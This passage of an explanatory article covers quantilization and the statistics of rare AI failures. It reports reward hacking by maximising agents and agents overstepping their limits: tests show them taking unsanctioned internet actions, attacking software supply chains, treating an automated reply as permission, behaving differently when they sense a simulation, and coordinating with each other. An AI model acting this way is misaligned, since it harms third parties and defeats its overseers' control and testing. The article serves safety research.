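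Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to look for such a middle range. They study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes, and set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe while simple or random behaviour is safe. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause serious damage. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can produce valuable results. These conclusions depend on their conditions, and random actions might be dangerous in a real system.

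Choosing q remains difficult because the best value depends on harms the designer can't see. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed a version of quantilization for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. The researchers had to set the threshold by hand and left open whether an agent could adjust it while learning.

### What a quantilizer might build

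An agent that seeks only a good enough result might still build a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very effective at producing that result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer must choose its actions from the base distribution. If people in its position almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if doing so would raise its score.

Whether that reply holds depends on the task. Programmers routinely write software that searches for the highest score, so an agent imitating programmers might write such software too. The 1/q limit still applies to the resulting harm, provided that the base distribution's expected harm includes any harm the software does later.

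*Embedded Agency* also objects that quantilization does not seem likely to "tile", meaning a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too. The limit keeps dangerous successors rare if they were rare to begin with, but it does not require any successor to follow the same rule.

### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in 2019. In each, he gave the agent a flawed score and recordings of people playing. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the highest-scoring recordings, with q between 50% and 1%. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed score.

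| Task | Score given to the agent | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximiser did in all three tasks. Only the quantilizer with q = 1% in Hopper clearly did better than imitating everybody. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating everybody.

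These results do not match the theory closely. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the goal was a penalty for the bumper trick, yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where the guarantee did not apply. In the Hopper recordings, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top 1% were good examples to imitate. Video Pinball had only 380 recordings, so its top 1% was about four games, which gave the system very little to learn from.

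### Limiting selection in language models

Developers often keep a language model close to its base version by penalising KL divergence, but this is a much weaker safeguard than a cap on how much more likely each output can become. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its base distribution. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million output can become under three kinds of limit, each set at this quantilizer's level.

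| What the limit controls | Highest possible chance of the output |
|---|---|
| The increase for each output | 0.01% |
| The average increase (chi-squared divergence) | 1% |
| The average logarithm of the increase (KL divergence) | 38% |

The KL limit permits so much because even a 380,000-fold increase has a logarithm of only about 13.

Wachi and colleagues use the chi-squared limit in constrained pessimistic sampling, a method that discards candidates that fail the safety filter, then draws at random from the rest, favouring those with higher rewards to a set degree. The limit on unsafe results no longer depends on the number of candidates, but it can still be loose. If 1% of the accepted outputs are unsafe and the average increase in probability may be as high as fourfold, up to 18% of the selected outputs can be unsafe. The researchers add that the method cannot remove unsafe outputs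 that the filter lets through, and that with some reward models it is no safer than taking the best candidate.

Other recent methods still search for the best candidate but restrain the search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best strength of selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the reward of unfamiliar answers before choosing the one with the highest reward. Unlike a quantilizer, which treats a strange action like any other in the top fraction, this method can reject it. But it works only if the measure of unfamiliarity is high for answers that exploit the reward model and low for good ones.

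*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward any method can achieve for a given KL divergence. This suggests that more elaborate methods could gain little extra reward at the same divergence, though they could still be better at preventing rare disasters.

Building a true quantilizer is still an unsolved problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page last edited in 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A writer at the research organisation Forethought, comparing quantilizers with AIs that avoid risk, also describes how to train one as an open question. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, which would save the computation needed to sample for every answer. Carey trained his networks in much the same way, and he notes that the guarantee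 covers the exact quantilizer, not a network's approximation of it.

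## Rare behaviour: what happens by chance over millions of runs

A quantilizer keeps rare harmful actions rare, but even a very rare action is likely to happen eventually if a system makes enough choices. Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model may answer billions a day. A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore happen every day once the model is in use.

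### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of doing something harmful on each run. A test of 1,000 runs will miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time. The chance that it happens at least once in a million runs is 63%, from the coverage formula 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000. In 100 million runs, it happens 100 times on average.

If a behaviour has probability p of occurring in each run, the chance of 1,000 runs without it is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A tester who has seen 1,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives almost the same limit.

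| Clean test runs | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This calculation treats all runs alike, but some prompts are far more likely than others to make a model misbehave, and a tester can learn from those differences.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

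*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. A single trial will probably record a refusal, but the elicitation probability shows how close the model came to failing.

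The researchers use the highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest in a much larger one:

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the sample.
3. They fit a straight line, log(share of prompts that score above s) = a × s + b, where a is negative.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 100,000, for example, should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

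The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which this line is approximately straight at high scores.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here is a made-up example in which that factor is two-thirds:

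| Number of prompts | −log p for the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

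The new method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But 72% of the new method's forecasts came within a factor of ten, so the average must include some very large misses. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

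A more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The errors were much smaller, typically a factor of about 1.5. But the test covered only 10,000 prompts per topic, and sampling each prompt 100 times or more takes a lot of compute.

Jones and colleagues also examined behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Using only samples in which no system prompt had led the model to choose such an answer, they forecast how many prompts would do so in the full set. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as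 an agent.

The combined risk across all prompts matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of eliciting the behaviour, no single prompt looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them produces it.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts also depend on just ten measurements, and the researchers checked them only up to 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than that.

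### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an earlier paper from the Alignment Research Center, studied a more controlled version of the problem. Wu and Hilton used small language models with one to four layers, always took the most likely next token, and drew the input at random from a precisely defined distribution. They tried to estimate how often the model would produce a given token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

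To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input that produces the token would normally appear once in a million draws but appears once in 100 under the new distribution. Each appearance then counts as 1/10,000 of a case. A thousand draws contain about ten appearances, which add up to about 0.001 cases. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million.

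The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate how often the model would produce the token. One version splits each set of values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion artificial sets of values.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling was generally the more accurate, but it has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so it may estimate zero when they are hard to find. Extrapolating from internal values avoids that search, but it can be wrong if the two parts it treats as independent are not.

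Jones and colleagues extended this work from single tokens in small models to broader behaviours in commercial ones, but no longer used precisely defined inputs. The Alignment Research Center later continued the mathematical side by trying to replace sampling with calculation.

### One agent, different outcomes

Some unwanted behaviour in 2026 was common enough to count directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two simulated hacking exercises 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

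| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 21%, a tester who ran Mythos 5 only three times would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% to 15% for Sol.

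These rates come from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and given the agents internet access to download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Still, AISI says that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly.

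In September, AISI reported on another test, this time entirely in simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The hacking filters were off in this test too.

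With ten independent runs of each model, a tester would have a 97% chance of catching Astra at least once, but only a 48% chance of catching Sol. Similarly, the zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean its true rate is zero. A model with 50 clean runs could still have a true rate as high as 5.8%, which is close to Sol's.

Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

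### Rates that belong to a situation

Other tests rank the two OpenAI models in the opposite order. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in browsing and workplace tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so 1,000 such tasks would have a 47% chance of producing at least one serious case.

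Both results can be true, because a model doesn't have a single rate of misbehaviour. Sol attacked the supply chain in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs and attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time in a separate set of AISI hacking tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The tests use different tasks and different definitions of misbehaviour.

Anthropic found an even wider range of rates after discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. However, very few of the transcripts searched involved a hacking exercise with an open connection. When Anthropic recreated such an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos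 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic saw no sign of behaviour this serious in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, so running them more times would not have covered that situation.

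A good outcome can also be luck. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued attacking.

Searches of past records can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that included the fourth incident. If reviewers notice only half of all cases, 1,000 apparently clean runs rule out only rates above about 0.6%, double the limit that would apply if they noticed every case.

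### When runs are not independent

The coverage formula assumes that one run's outcome says nothing about another's, beyond what the overall rate already says. Copies of a model that share a prompt break this assumption. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous prompt produces the harmful behaviour once in 1,000 runs. The overall rate is one in a million, but the pattern of cases depends on how the prompts are distributed:

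| | A new prompt for every run | One prompt for all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cases in a million runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one case | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of cases, if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000 |

A company that gives every copy of its agent the same instructions will probably see no cases, but if those instructions are dangerous, it will see about 1,000. For the same reason, 1,000 clean runs of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework that accounts for this kind of grouping in test results.

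Runs can also influence one another directly. In AISI's July exercises, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. The ten runs with unsanctioned actions were therefore not all independent, so intervals that assume independence are probably too narrow.

For example, suppose 100 runs happen in sequence, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving until one does. That run leaves behind something that raises the chance to 20% for every later run. The chance that at least one run misbehaves is still 63%, but the average number that misbehave rises from 1 to about 8. A test that wipes the environment after every run would measure the 1% chance correctly but could not detect the rise to 20%.
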